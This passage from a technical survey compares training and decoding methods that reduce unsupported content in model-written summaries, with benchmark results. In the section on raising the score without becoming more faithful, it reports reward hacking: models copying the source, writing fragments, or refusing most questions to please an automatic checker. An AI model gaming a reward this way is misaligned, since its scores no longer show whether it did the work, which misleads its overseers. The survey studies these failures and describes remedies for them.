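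They tested the method on XL-Sum, a multilingual news dataset, against a standard method for transferring a model between languages. Averaged over the six languages, the faithfulness score, mFACT, rose from 33.1 to 34.3, and ROUGE-1 rose from 24.8 to 25.4. Faithfulness improved most in Chinese, from 39.6 to 43.2, but fell in French, from 38.7 to 36.8. It hardly changed in Hindi, where ROUGE-1 fell by a point.

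Human readers preferred the new summaries for faithfulness in all six languages, including French. The test covered only nine articles per language, with three readers for each, and the readers agreed only weakly. The paper's abstract says the method "drastically" increases faithfulness, which is hard to reconcile with an average gain of about one point. The gain may be small partly because weighting a whole reference does not change the balance between its supported and unsupported words.

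Another option is to keep every weight at 1 and tell the model how reliable each example is. Filippova (2020) did this in *Controlled Hallucinations* by adding tags called control codes to the input. The task was to write the opening sentence of a biography from a table of facts, rather than to summarize a text. An earlier study of the dataset, WikiBio, found that 62% of its references contained information that was not in the table.

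Filippova sorted the training examples into five levels of noise and put a tag for the level in front of each input. The model learned to associate each tag with an amount of unsupported material. When writing about a new person, it always received the tag for the cleanest level.

Two versions measured noise in different ways. One used the share of the reference's words that do not appear in the table. The other compared the ordinary model with a language model that was not given the table. Suppose the table gives a person's profession but not their nationality, and the reference says "french writer". Because the table lists "writer", the model with the table gives "french" a lower probability than the other model does, which suggests that "french" did not come from the table.

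Three people rated the sentences for each of 200 tables. The results below include BLEU scores, which, like ROUGE scores, measure overlap with the reference.

| Training | Faithful (%) | Table cells expressed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51 | 4.5 | 41.0 |
| Tags based on word overlap | 76 | 4.3 | 36.5 |
| Tags based on comparing models | 66 | 4.5 | 36.1 |

Both versions were much more faithful, and the second lost no content. BLEU fell, as expected when a model stops imitating the references' extra details. Training only on the cleanest fifth of the data gave a BLEU of just 31.9, and the sentences that model generated left out more of the table, by an automatic measure. So the noisy examples were still useful for learning how to write.

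These gains may not carry over to news articles, where noise in a reference is much harder to measure. A table lists its facts explicitly, while an article can support a statement without containing any of its words. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (2023) used similar tags for text written from a network of facts, and measured noise with a language model instead of counting shared words.

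### Cleaning the data for language models

Recent studies of language models select or correct the training examples and seldom adjust weights inside the loss. Selection is equivalent to giving each example a weight of 0 or 1. Correction replaces unsupported wording with supported wording, so the model has a target to train on where masking would leave none.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues tested correction on summaries that explain a hospital stay to the patient (*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, 2024). Like the BBC's opening sentences, doctors' summaries often include facts that are missing from the source, in this case the notes given to the model. Two medical students marked these facts in 100 summaries, and the team removed or replaced them by hand.

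They then trained Llama 2 70B on either the original or the cleaned summaries. They did not train GPT-4, but in two of the tests they included five examples in its prompt. The table gives averages over summaries for 20 patients.

| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
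| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, none | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the examples reduced Llama 2's hallucinations by about 40%, and the summaries left out no more key facts than before. The counts varied widely between patients, so the size of the effect is uncertain. GPT-4 did almost as well without examples as with cleaned ones, which suggests that cleaning helped mainly by avoiding the harm done by the original examples.

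A later study of the same task found that this harm can be large. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026), clinicians counted hallucinations without knowing which model had written each summary. Llama 3.1 8B produced 29 hallucinations when only prompted, and 57 after training on summaries written by clinicians. Unsupported medical procedures rose from 2 to 11. Even so, the trained model's summaries were rated more fluent, at 4.53 compared with 4.05.

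GPT-5, a stronger model, still produced 36 hallucinations with a prompt alone. Llama 3.1 8B had its lowest count, 15, after being trained to prefer corrected versions of its own summaries. Seethakantha and colleagues did not test a weighted loss or cleaned references, so their results show the harm from noisy references but not how much of it reweighting would undo.

Other researchers no longer use the original references. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, note that people generally prefer summaries by language models to the references in standard datasets. They had four small models summarize articles and dialogues, and used GPT-4o to mark unsupported passages. GPT-4o marked such passages in 25% of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of XSum articles and in 70% of those by a model with 1 billion parameters.

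The baseline trained each model only on the summaries without marks. For Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o rated the consistency of the model's summaries at about 4.6 on dialogues and on XSum, and 4.7 on CNN/DailyMail. The reported results do not include the untrained models, so they do not show how much the filtering helped. Models also trained on the marked passages, as examples of what to avoid, scored higher on all three datasets. However, GPT-4o both marked the training data and rated the results, so the ratings may favor models that learned its judgements.

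*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) instead filters for training examples whose content is already familiar to the model, because earlier studies found that training on unfamiliar facts makes models overconfident. Familiarity alone would be a poor test for summarization, because the model should also learn from summaries that accurately repeat unfamiliar facts, such as those in an article about an unknown footballer.

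Giving less weight to unfaithful references is therefore most useful to an organization that has to train on its own human-written summaries, for example to teach a model a required format, and has too many to correct by hand. The organization should still compare the trained model with the same model given only a prompt, since the untrained Llama 3.1 made about half as many errors on the hospital summaries.

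## Can a model be trained to prefer faithful summaries?

Giving an unsupported word no weight during training stops a model from learning it, but does not teach the model that the word is wrong. Other training methods teach this by showing the model false text to avoid or by rewarding it for text that the source supports. In one test with human raters, the share of faithful XSum summaries roughly doubled. In another, hallucinations in hospital summaries fell by about half. The main danger is that a model can also raise its score by copying the source or writing very little.

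### Lowering the probability of false text

Ordinary training raises the probability of the words in a reference summary. Unlikelihood training does the opposite with the words of a false summary. If the model gives such a word a probability of p, then:

loss = −log(1 − p)

The loss is 2.3 when the model assigns a word a probability of 0.9 and 0.1 when the probability is 0.1, so the penalty is greatest for the most probable wrong words. But a false summary also contains many correct words, and this loss penalizes them too.

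Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, compared unlikelihood training with a contrastive method that works on whole summaries. For each article, they took the reference summary, a second correct version produced by translating the reference into German and back, and several false summaries. The model represents each summary as a vector h, mainly by averaging the decoder's outputs for its words. For two correct summaries i and j:

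loss = −log [ exp(sim(h_i, h_j)) / Σ_k exp(sim(h_i, h_k)) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and k runs over all the article's summaries except i. Suppose there is only one false summary, its similarity to summary i is 0.8, and the other correct summary's similarity to i is 0.9. The loss is then 0.64. Reducing the false summary's similarity to 0.2 cuts the loss to 0.40. Training adds this loss to the ordinary one, which still trains the model to write.

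The false summaries need to resemble the errors that summarizers really make. One reference reports that a short-eared owl found emaciated in Flintshire is recovering. Cao and Wang used several ways to corrupt it:

| Method | False version |
|---|---|
| Swap a name for another from the article | The owl was in Bettisfield |
| Blank out a relation and let BART fill it in without the article | The owl was dead, in London |
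| Let a summarizer rewrite the reference from a name onwards | The owl was in Nottinghamshire and is now at a wildlife centre |
| Use a summarizer's own output when it is unsure of a name or number | A golden owl was in a former coal mine in Lancashire |

The last method relies on BART's tendency to give false additions lower probabilities than true ones. In one summary about the footballer Wayne Rooney, BART gave a probability of 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was the wrong opponent, and 0.92 to "Wayne", which was correct but missing from the article.

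Three judges compared the new summaries of 100 articles from each dataset with summaries from a BART model trained in the usual way. The table shows how often they rated the new summary better or worse. The rest were ties.

| Dataset and training | More factual (%) | Less factual (%) | More informative (%) | Less informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum: unlikelihood | 26.3 | 11.7 | 6.3 | 13.0 |
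| XSum: contrastive, with uncertain summaries | 31.3 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| XSum: contrastive, with other articles' summaries | 21.7 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 14.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail: unlikelihood | 17.3 | 3.0 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail: contrastive, with uncertain summaries | 20.0 | 2.3 | 15.7 | 8.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail: contrastive, with other articles' summaries | 20.7 | 2.3 | 17.3 | 8.0 |

Both kinds of training made the summaries more factual. On XSum, the summaries also became somewhat less informative, although the paper describes its best contrastive model as more informative there. On CNN/DailyMail, summaries with realistic errors were no more useful for training than correct summaries of unrelated articles.

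The human test does not show which loss is better, because the unlikelihood model was trained on a different set of false summaries. When both methods used the same false summaries, contrastive training scored higher on QuestEval, a question-answering measure, in 12 of 14 comparisons using BART and 11 of 14 using PEGASUS. But the gains were small. On XSum, the best single set of false summaries raised BART's score from 33.09 to 33.35.

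### Penalizing only the wrong words

In their study of span-level training, Huang and colleagues (October 2025) apply the penalty only to the passages that GPT-4o marked as unsupported. They gave GPT-4o each source and summary with two worked examples, and asked it to explain its reasoning before listing the exact passages. In one example, a summary gives 76 deaths in an air crash that killed 67 people, and the label covers only the number "76".

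GPT-4o marked only 11.6% of the tokens in Llama 3.1 8B's flawed XSum summaries, so penalizing whole summaries would also penalize more than seven acceptable tokens for every marked one.

The study compared three ways to use the flawed summaries, with a weight ε for them and 1 − ε for the clean ones:

- Unlikelihood training adds −ε log(1 − p) for each marked token.
- Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary loss and adds ε log p for each marked token.
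- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on clean summaries and another on flawed ones. It then adds the first copy's change in weights to the original model and subtracts the second's: θ = θ_original + (1 − ε)τ_clean − ετ_flawed.

The next table gives GPT-4o's consistency ratings, out of 5, for Llama 3.1 8B. SAMSum is a collection of messenger conversations.

| Training | CNN/DailyMail | SAMSum | XSum |
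|---|---|---|---|
| Clean summaries only | 4.73 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.63 |
| Unlikelihood | 4.80 | 4.75 | 4.70 |
| Task vector negation | 4.79 | 4.76 | 4.69 |

Unlikelihood training was the most reliable method, raising the rating for all four models on all three datasets. Task vector negation lowered the rating on every dataset for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. Gradient ascent helped only slightly and needed a small ε of 0.01, because larger values could leave the model unable to write coherent text.

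The formulas suggest why. When a wrong token's probability falls from 10% to 1%, the unlikelihood loss drops from 0.105 to 0.010, so lowering the probability further gains almost nothing. With gradient ascent, the loss drops by another 2.3 every time the probability falls by a factor of ten, so training keeps lowering it long after the token has become harmless.

In one SAMSum conversation, Robert agrees to collect balloons for Pam and asks her to text him the store's address. The model trained only on clean summaries wrote that Robert would provide the address. The model that also had unlikelihood training correctly wrote that he asked for it.

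AlignScore, a separate program that measures how well a source supports a text, also gave higher scores after unlikelihood training. On XSum, its score for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.906 to 0.919. The study included no human judges and did not report whether the summaries became shorter or closer to the source's wording.

### Rewarding summaries that the source entails

Reinforcement learning needs no examples of false summaries. The model writes a summary, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an entailment classifier as the scorer. They started from T5, already trained on XSum in the ordinary way, and gave each complete summary this reward:

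reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailed) + α × Σ log(p_start / p_now)

P(entailed) is the classifier's probability that the article entails the summary. For each token in the summary, the sum compares the probability the starting model gives it with the probability the current model gives it. This sum is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Because the current model writes the summaries, the sum is negative on average unless the two models agree.

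The penalty discourages the model from abandoning what it has learned about summarizing. Suppose it learns to copy a 20-token sentence, raising the probability of each token from 0.01 to 0.9. With α at 0.1, the penalty is about 9. If copying raises the entailment probability from 0.1 to 1, the entailment reward rises by only about 2.1, so the net reward falls.

The team tested a weak penalty (α = 0.1) and a strong one (α = 0.2). The stronger setting also made the model's word choices less random. For 100 XSum articles, three raters judged each summary by answering yes or no to each question. The last two columns come from the full test set.

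| Summaries | Faithful (%) | Important content (%) | Concise (%) | Entailed, by the classifier (%) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 63.9 | 21.7 |
| Trained only on entailed references | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 74.5 | 20.7 |
| Reward, strong penalty | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 83.2 | 20.1 |
| Reward, weak penalty | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 94.7 | 17.7 |
| BBC references | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 | not reported | not reported |

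The rise from 27.3% to 56.6% is far larger than the margin of error, about five or six points for each figure. The same classifier was much less effective when used to filter the training data, which resulted in 31.3% faithfulness.

To see what the model had learned, the team examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's label changed during training, nearly always from not entailed to entailed. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as a place or a time. In 13, it had replaced a specific claim with a broader one, for example changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. The model became more faithful partly by giving less information, but the raters thought its summaries covered the important content better than before.

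The classifier accepted 94.7% of these summaries, but a majority of raters rejected 39 of the 100 they saw. In 28 of those 39, the problem was a small addition such as a name, number or job title, and the classifier had accepted most of these. Further training against the same classifier cannot remove errors it misses.

### Practising on invented questions

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided entailment classifiers during training because a program can check a short answer more reliably than a summary. Their method, CANOE, trains on 10,000 questions with passages that GPT-4o wrote from Wikidata facts. Half the passages contain deliberately false facts. For example, if a passage states that Super Mario comes from Canada, the model must answer "Canada" despite what it has learned.

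For each question, the model writes its reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer. It can earn one point for each of three things:

- The short answer is correct.
- The model can find the correct short answer again when it sees only its long answer instead of the passage.
- The response has the required format.

CANOE builds on an algorithm called GRPO, which generates a group of responses to the same question (seven in this case) and compares their rewards:

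advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, as in the study by Roit and colleagues.

Although CANOE used no summaries in training, it improved summarization. An XSum summary counted as faithful only if the checking program MiniCheck found support for every statement. The share of faithful summaries rose from 64.2% to 74.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 63.4% to 72.4% for Qwen2.5 7B. The paper emphasizes that CANOE beats GPT-4o on average across 11 tasks, but GPT-4o was still ahead on XSum, with 80.7%. The paper also reports that three doctoral students found fewer hallucinations with CANOE, but only 30 of the 90 examples they compared were summaries.

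### Learning from pairs of summaries

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, needs neither a reward program during training nor new summaries at every step. It uses a fixed set of pairs, each with a better summary y⁺ and a worse one y⁻ of the same source:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here p is the current model's probability for a summary, p₀ is the starting model's, and σ is the sigmoid function. The number β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. The loss falls when the better summary gains probability relative to the worse one.

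The loss depends only on how the probability of y⁺ changes relative to that of y⁻. Doubling the probability of y⁺ and halving that of y⁻ gives the same loss as halving the probability of y⁺ and cutting that of y⁻ to an eighth. In the second case the model has become less likely to write either summary, so a lower loss does not guarantee better writing.

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) generated the worse summaries automatically in *SCOPE*. They first trained a model on half of the data in the ordinary way. For each article in the other half, they used the reference summary as the better one and produced a worse one with two models. At each step, the original pretrained model chose the next token without access to the article with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the dataset. Otherwise, the trained model chose it based on the article. The result is fairly fluent text that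 starts from the source but drifts toward what the pretrained model would generate without it.

Too little noise leaves the two summaries so similar that training lowers the probability of both, and the model starts to repeat itself. Too much noise makes the false summary easy to recognize, and the model learns almost nothing.

These are the AlignScore results for Llama 2 7B, multiplied by 100, with ROUGE-L for comparison. The PubMed task is to summarize the conclusions of medical papers.

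| Dataset | AlignScore: ordinary | AlignScore: CLIFF | AlignScore: SCOPE | ROUGE-L: ordinary | ROUGE-L: SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 80.7 | 81.3 | 83.7 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| XSum | 56.3 | 57.5 | 65.1 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| PubMed | 46.9 | 45.6 | 58.2 | 24.6 | 24.0 |

SCOPE was clearly better than CLIFF's contrastive loss, which hardly helped this larger model. In a second check, GPT-4 rated the SCOPE summary more faithful than the ordinary one for 61% of XSum articles and less faithful for 36%. Si and colleagues also trained two newer models with SCOPE on XSum, which raised the share of faithful summaries by about five to six percentage points over the untrained models.

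SCOPE's human evaluation covers table descriptions, not summaries. Five annotators compared 125 pairs of descriptions and preferred SCOPE's in 40% and the ordinary model's in 15%. SCOPE also treats the reference as the better text in every training pair, which is questionable for XSum, where most references contain unsupported content.

Seethakantha and colleagues avoid this problem in their work on hospital summaries. Their model writes a summary, then revises it using a program that detects hallucinations. The revision becomes y⁺ and the first draft y⁻, so the process needs no human labels. After DPO, the model benefits from the corrections without having to revise its text. Clinicians found about half as many hallucinations in this model's summaries as in those produced with a prompt alone. This is the clearest evidence from human evaluation for preference training on summaries, though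 it comes from a single medical task.

Another way to choose the better summary is to combine several checking programs, as *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) does. This makes sense if the programs make different mistakes, because the model is then less likely to learn to make errors that any one of them misses.

### Raising the score without becoming more faithful

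An article entails its own first sentence, so a model could get a perfect entailment reward by copying that sentence every time. A model could also raise its reward by writing less. If each claim has an independent 90% chance of being supported, a three-claim summary has a 73% chance of being entirely faithful, compared with 90% for a one-claim summary. Exploiting a reward in these ways is called reward gaming or reward hacking.

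Roit and colleagues saw this happen with their smallest model, which had 220 million parameters. Its summaries shrank to about half the length of the references despite the KL penalty. The 11-billion-parameter model in the table did not collapse this way. With the weak penalty, its summaries became about four tokens shorter, and copied passages grew only slightly longer.

The first version of CANOE, trained using GRPO with short questions alone, learned to answer with fragments of the source. Its entire summary of an article about the rescue of a struggling comedy club was "Comedy clubs". GPT-4o gave this version an average quality score of 23.5 for longer texts, compared with 79.7 for the final method. Adding a long answer with a separate reward corrected the problem. In principle, a model could still earn that reward by copying the whole passage. The team added a length reward to prevent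 this, but it made no significant difference.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied the problem in more detail in October 2026. Their models answer questions from retrieved passages, and the reward is the share of sentences that a checking program accepts. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, s_c the share of copied sentences that are supported, and s_a the same share for sentences the model writes itself, then:

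reward = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

In one set of answers that people labelled, 98.1% of copied sentences were supported, compared with 87.8% of the others. At those rates, copying 80% of sentences instead of 20% raises the reward from 0.90 to 0.96, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

The team then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, with and without two common safeguards, and also tried DPO. The exact-match score measures how fully the answers contain the expected facts.

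| Training | Supported sentences (%) | Copied text (%) | Words per answer | Refusals (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

Every method raised the reward and lowered the exact-match score. The KL penalty stopped the increase in copying but more than doubled refusals. With a penalty on copying, the model refused to answer most questions, and many of its sentences were uninformative, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

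Pham and colleagues solve this by scoring sentences separately. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, if it adds something to the question, and if the passages support it. They then use GRPO's formula to compare this credit with the average for all sentences in the group of answers. A copied sentence therefore gains nothing from appearing in an otherwise good answer.

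Across four models and five datasets, this training reduced the error rate in the models' own sentences by a median of 38%, and the answers contained a median of 46% more supported sentences of this kind. Human annotators confirmed the fall in errors. Two language models that compared whole answers rated them about as good as the untrained models' answers, and rated no other training method's answers above the untrained models' answers. The study did not test summaries, and its check for empty sentences depends on having a question, so a summarizer would need a different check.

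*HARPO* (October 2026) does include summarization. It rewards good writing only when its reward model finds no hallucination, so a fluent but false summary should earn nothing for its style. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, this led to fewer hallucinations in summaries than mixing the rewards for writing and faithfulness. But if the reward model misses a hallucination, the response still earns the writing reward. The same reward model also measured the final hallucination rates, so some of the measured improvement may reflect errors it cannot detect.

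## Can unsupported content be removed during or after writing?

Some unsupported content can be removed without retraining the summarizer, by changing how it picks each word, choosing among several drafts, or correcting the finished text. In one human test, the best of these methods raised the share of XSum summaries without factual errors from 43.5% to 56.5%, but it took nearly eight times as long as the simplest method of generating a summary. Programs that correct finished summaries fix some errors, mostly wrong names, but occasionally damage correct sentences.

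### Subtracting the model's habits

A model may write a word because the source supports it or because the word usually follows the ones before it. To separate the two, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, ran the same model twice at every step, once with the source and once without. Their method, context-aware decoding, combines the two raw scores for each possible next word:

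new score = (1 + α) × score with the source − α × score without it

At α = 0, nothing changes. The team used 0.5 for summaries. With that setting, two invented words would score as follows:

| Next word | Score with the source | Score without it | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Habitual | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.05 |

Before the adjustment, the habitual word is about 1.2 times as probable as the supported one. Afterward, it is half as probable. A word that scores the same in both runs keeps its score. Unlike BLooP's bonus for word pairs from the source, this adjustment can also favor a paraphrase that the source makes more likely.

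One XSum article reports the death of an Irish actor called Lally. The printed passage gives neither his first name nor his age, but ordinary decoding produced "Pat Lally" and "aged 82". With the adjustment, the model left out both details and named two television series that the article mentions.

Shi and colleagues tested the adjustment on eight models, and it raised every model's scores on both news datasets. The table shows three of these models, of which only FLAN-T5 had been trained to follow instructions. FactKB is an automatic factuality classifier.

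| Model | FactKB, CNN/DailyMail | FactKB, XSum | ROUGE-L, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 81.7 → 87.0 | 38.2 → 45.6 | 22.2 → 28.4 | 17.4 → 19.5 |
| LLaMA 30B | 76.8 → 87.8 | 47.7 → 66.4 | 25.8 → 31.8 | 18.7 → 22.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 90.4 → 93.1 | 29.8 → 35.0 | 25.4 → 27.1 | 19.4 → 20.0 |

These gains probably overstate the benefit. The comparison summaries came from random sampling, which draws each word from the most probable candidates. In a separate study, this method produced many more errors than always taking the top word. The adjustment widens the gaps between words that depend on the source, which also makes sampling less random. Some of the improvement may come from that alone. No human judges checked the summaries.

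The adjustment had the largest effect where the text contradicted what the model had learned. Researchers replaced the correct name in each passage with another and asked models questions about the passages. LLaMA 30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the adjustment, while FLAN-T5 11B rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%. Current models usually follow the supplied text without help, so they probably have less to gain too.

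With unaltered passages, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's earlier training on the same questions. The formula could cause such a fall because it gives little or no boost to a right answer that the model already scores highly without the passage. Suppose the right word scores 3.0 both with and without the passage, and a wrong word scores 2.6 with it and 0.5 without. The formula leaves the right word at 3.0 but raises the wrong one to 3.65. A follow-up paper, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), aims to prevent such losses.

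The method also treats every word that the source makes more likely as if the source supported it. In Xu and Durrett's experiment, the word "minister" raised the probability of "Cameron" after "David" from 1% to 90%. Context-aware decoding would multiply the odds of "Cameron", relative to a word that the source does not affect, by a further 9.5, whether or not the article was about David Cameron. For the same reason, the method does little to prevent sentences like the one about Robert Downey Jr., in which every word came from the source but the model connected them wrongly.

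### Subtracting only when the model is uncertain

Subtracting at every step also disturbs words that were never in doubt. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, therefore did it only where the model seemed likely to start a hallucination. They measured the model's uncertainty by its entropy:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w), summed over all possible next words

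If a model splits its probability equally among four names, H is 1.39. If it gives one name 97% and the other three 1% each, H is 0.17.

The team used the 500 XSum references in which annotators working for Maynez and colleagues had marked the unsupported words. For BART, the average entropy was 3.12 at the first word of a hallucination and 2.39 at supported words. For a Transformer without pretraining, the figures were 4.20 and 3.69. Their explanation is that when a model's prediction of the next word is uncertain, it falls back on words that were common in its training data.

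Their method leaves the score alone when H is below a threshold τ. Above it, the score becomes:

log p(word, given the source) − λ × log p(word, without the source)

A separate language model, trained on XSum, supplies the second probability, and λ sets the strength of the subtraction. Subtracting at every step lowered ROUGE-L by 3.13%, while subtracting only at uncertain steps lowered it by 0.977%.

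The effect on hallucinations was small too. For BART, the average score of a hallucination's first word fell by 0.13, a 12% cut in its probability. The average scores of supported words and of a hallucination's later words fell by 0.07. One automatic measure of the finished summaries rose slightly, from 12.6% to 12.8% for BART and from 15.5% to 16.7% for the other model. Scores from FactCC, the consistency classifier that Zhu and colleagues used, fell for both models. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the first measure more because its developers trained it on XSum, but they had no human judgments to confirm that it was more reliable.

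Entropy is therefore more useful for flagging unsupported content than this method is for removing it. Entropy still misses some cases, because a model can be confident and wrong. The summarizer gave "Khan" a probability of 99% after "Sadiq" without seeing the article, so its entropy there would have been too low to trigger the subtraction.

### Looking ahead to the finished summary

A word can look harmless and still lead to a false sentence. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, dealt with this by completing the summary before committing to the next word. For each candidate word, the program writes the rest of the summary, compares the result with the source, and adds the comparison to the candidate's score:

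score = log p(summary so far) + w × faithfulness of the completed summary

The weight w sets how much faithfulness counts. Faithfulness is measured by how close in meaning the words of the completed summary are to words in the source. In the team's example, the model gives "World" a higher probability than "British" as the next word, but choosing "World" would lead to a false summary. The program picks "British" because it leads to a faithful one.

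The extra computation comes from generating text that the program then discards. For a 20-token summary with ten candidates at each step, the program has to generate up to 1,900 extra tokens and score 200 completed drafts.

Human judges looked for factual errors in summaries of 200 articles from each dataset. They compared lookahead with random sampling, greedy decoding (taking the most probable word each time), ordinary beam search, and a version that re-ranks the ten summaries from beam search. The last column shows how often other judges picked a method's summary as the most informative of the five, minus how often they picked it as the least informative, both as percentages.

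| Decoding method | XSum: no errors (%) | XSum: major errors (%) | CNN/DailyMail: no errors (%) | XSum: informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 32.0 | 55.0 | 81.5 | −20.5 |
| Greedy | 45.0 | 43.0 | 92.5 | 3.0 |
| Beam search | 43.5 | 44.5 | 98.0 | 1.8 |
| Beam search, re-ranked | 49.5 | 36.5 | 98.5 | 1.0 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5 | 31.5 | 98.5 | 17.7 |

On XSum, the share of error-free summaries was 13 points higher with lookahead than with beam search, and the judges also found lookahead's summaries the most informative. On CNN/DailyMail, there were almost no errors left to fix. The table also shows how much ordinary settings matter. Switching from random sampling to greedy decoding gained as much on XSum as lookahead did over beam search, with no extra computation.

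Lookahead took 3.00 seconds per summary, compared with 0.39 for greedy decoding. To avoid that delay, the team trained a second model on summaries written with lookahead and had it decode greedily, which took 0.49 seconds. Goyal and Durrett's relation-checking classifier gave error rates of 65.4% for ordinary greedy decoding, 52.5% for lookahead and 58.0% for the second model, so the second model kept more than half of the improvement.

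### Choosing among finished drafts

Letting the model finish several summaries and then picking one takes less compute. HERMAN did this by checking the numbers in each summary. A more general approach is to pick the summary that an entailment classifier scores as best supported by the source, but the first test of this went badly.

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, scored each sentence of a draft by the highest probability that any one source sentence entailed it, then averaged these scores over the draft. This method penalizes even a sentence that correctly combines two source sentences, because neither source sentence entails it alone.

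The team collected five drafts for each of 200 CNN/DailyMail articles from FastRL, a system that selects sentences and then rewrites them. For 107 articles, crowd workers found at least one correct and one incorrect draft, so a perfect classifier could have chosen a correct one every time. FastRL's own first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of these articles. Choosing drafts with a BERT-based classifier reduced this to 28.0%, the best result among the five classifiers tested. Two others increased the error rate, one of them to 51.4%, which was no better than picking at random.

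The BERT classifier was not available for the final test on 100 new articles, so the team used ESIM, another classifier that had helped slightly before. The share of summaries with errors rose from 26% to 29%, because ESIM replaced a wrong summary with a right one in 11 cases and did the reverse in 14.

In one example, the source says that a home "built for former australian prime minister malcolm fraser and his wife" had been opened for inspection a day after his death, but a draft said that the home "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five classifiers missed the error, giving the draft's sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%. Such classifiers tend to rely on shared words, so they can miss the kind of errors that copying models make.

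Later classifiers did better on 373 sentence pairs that Falke and colleagues had also collected, each with one correct and one incorrect sentence. ESIM scored the incorrect sentence higher in 32.4% of pairs, compared with 26.8% for Zhu and colleagues' version of FactCC. People chose the incorrect sentence in 16.1%. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) reports results close to the human level from checking grammatical relations one at a time.

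Maynez and colleagues tried selection on XSum, where errors are far more common. Their BERT-based classifier chose among four summaries of each article, one from each system in their study. Human annotators had already judged all of them, so the result did not depend on another automatic score:

| Summaries | Faithful (%) | Faithful or factual (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertS2S alone | 26.9 | 34.7 | 38.4 |
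| Chosen by entailment | 31.5 | 38.6 | 35.9 |
| Chosen after training on human labels | 31.7 | 38.8 | 37.3 |

Choosing summaries by entailment increased the number of faithful ones by 23 out of 500. ROUGE-1 fell because the classifier often had to pick a summary from one of the three weaker systems. Training the classifier on the annotators' labels recovered more than half of that loss but hardly improved faithfulness.

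To re-rank summaries in their own test, Wan and colleagues combined four automatic measures, weighted to match human judgements, because choosing by a single measure tends to raise the score on that measure and lower the others. On XSum, the error rate according to Goyal and Durrett's classifier fell by 12 points, from 63.5% to 51.5%. But this classifier was one of the four measures used to choose the summaries. The share of summaries that human judges found error-free rose by only six points, a difference too small to be certain of with 200 articles.

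### Choosing among sentences

A draft with one false sentence may also contain the best statement of the main point. Wang, Wang and Xu (August 2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, therefore select single sentences. A model writes several summaries, and a program splits them into sentences and scores each one for relevance and for support in the source. It then looks for the set with the highest total, up to a fixed number of sentences:

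total = Σ u_i − α Σ R_ij

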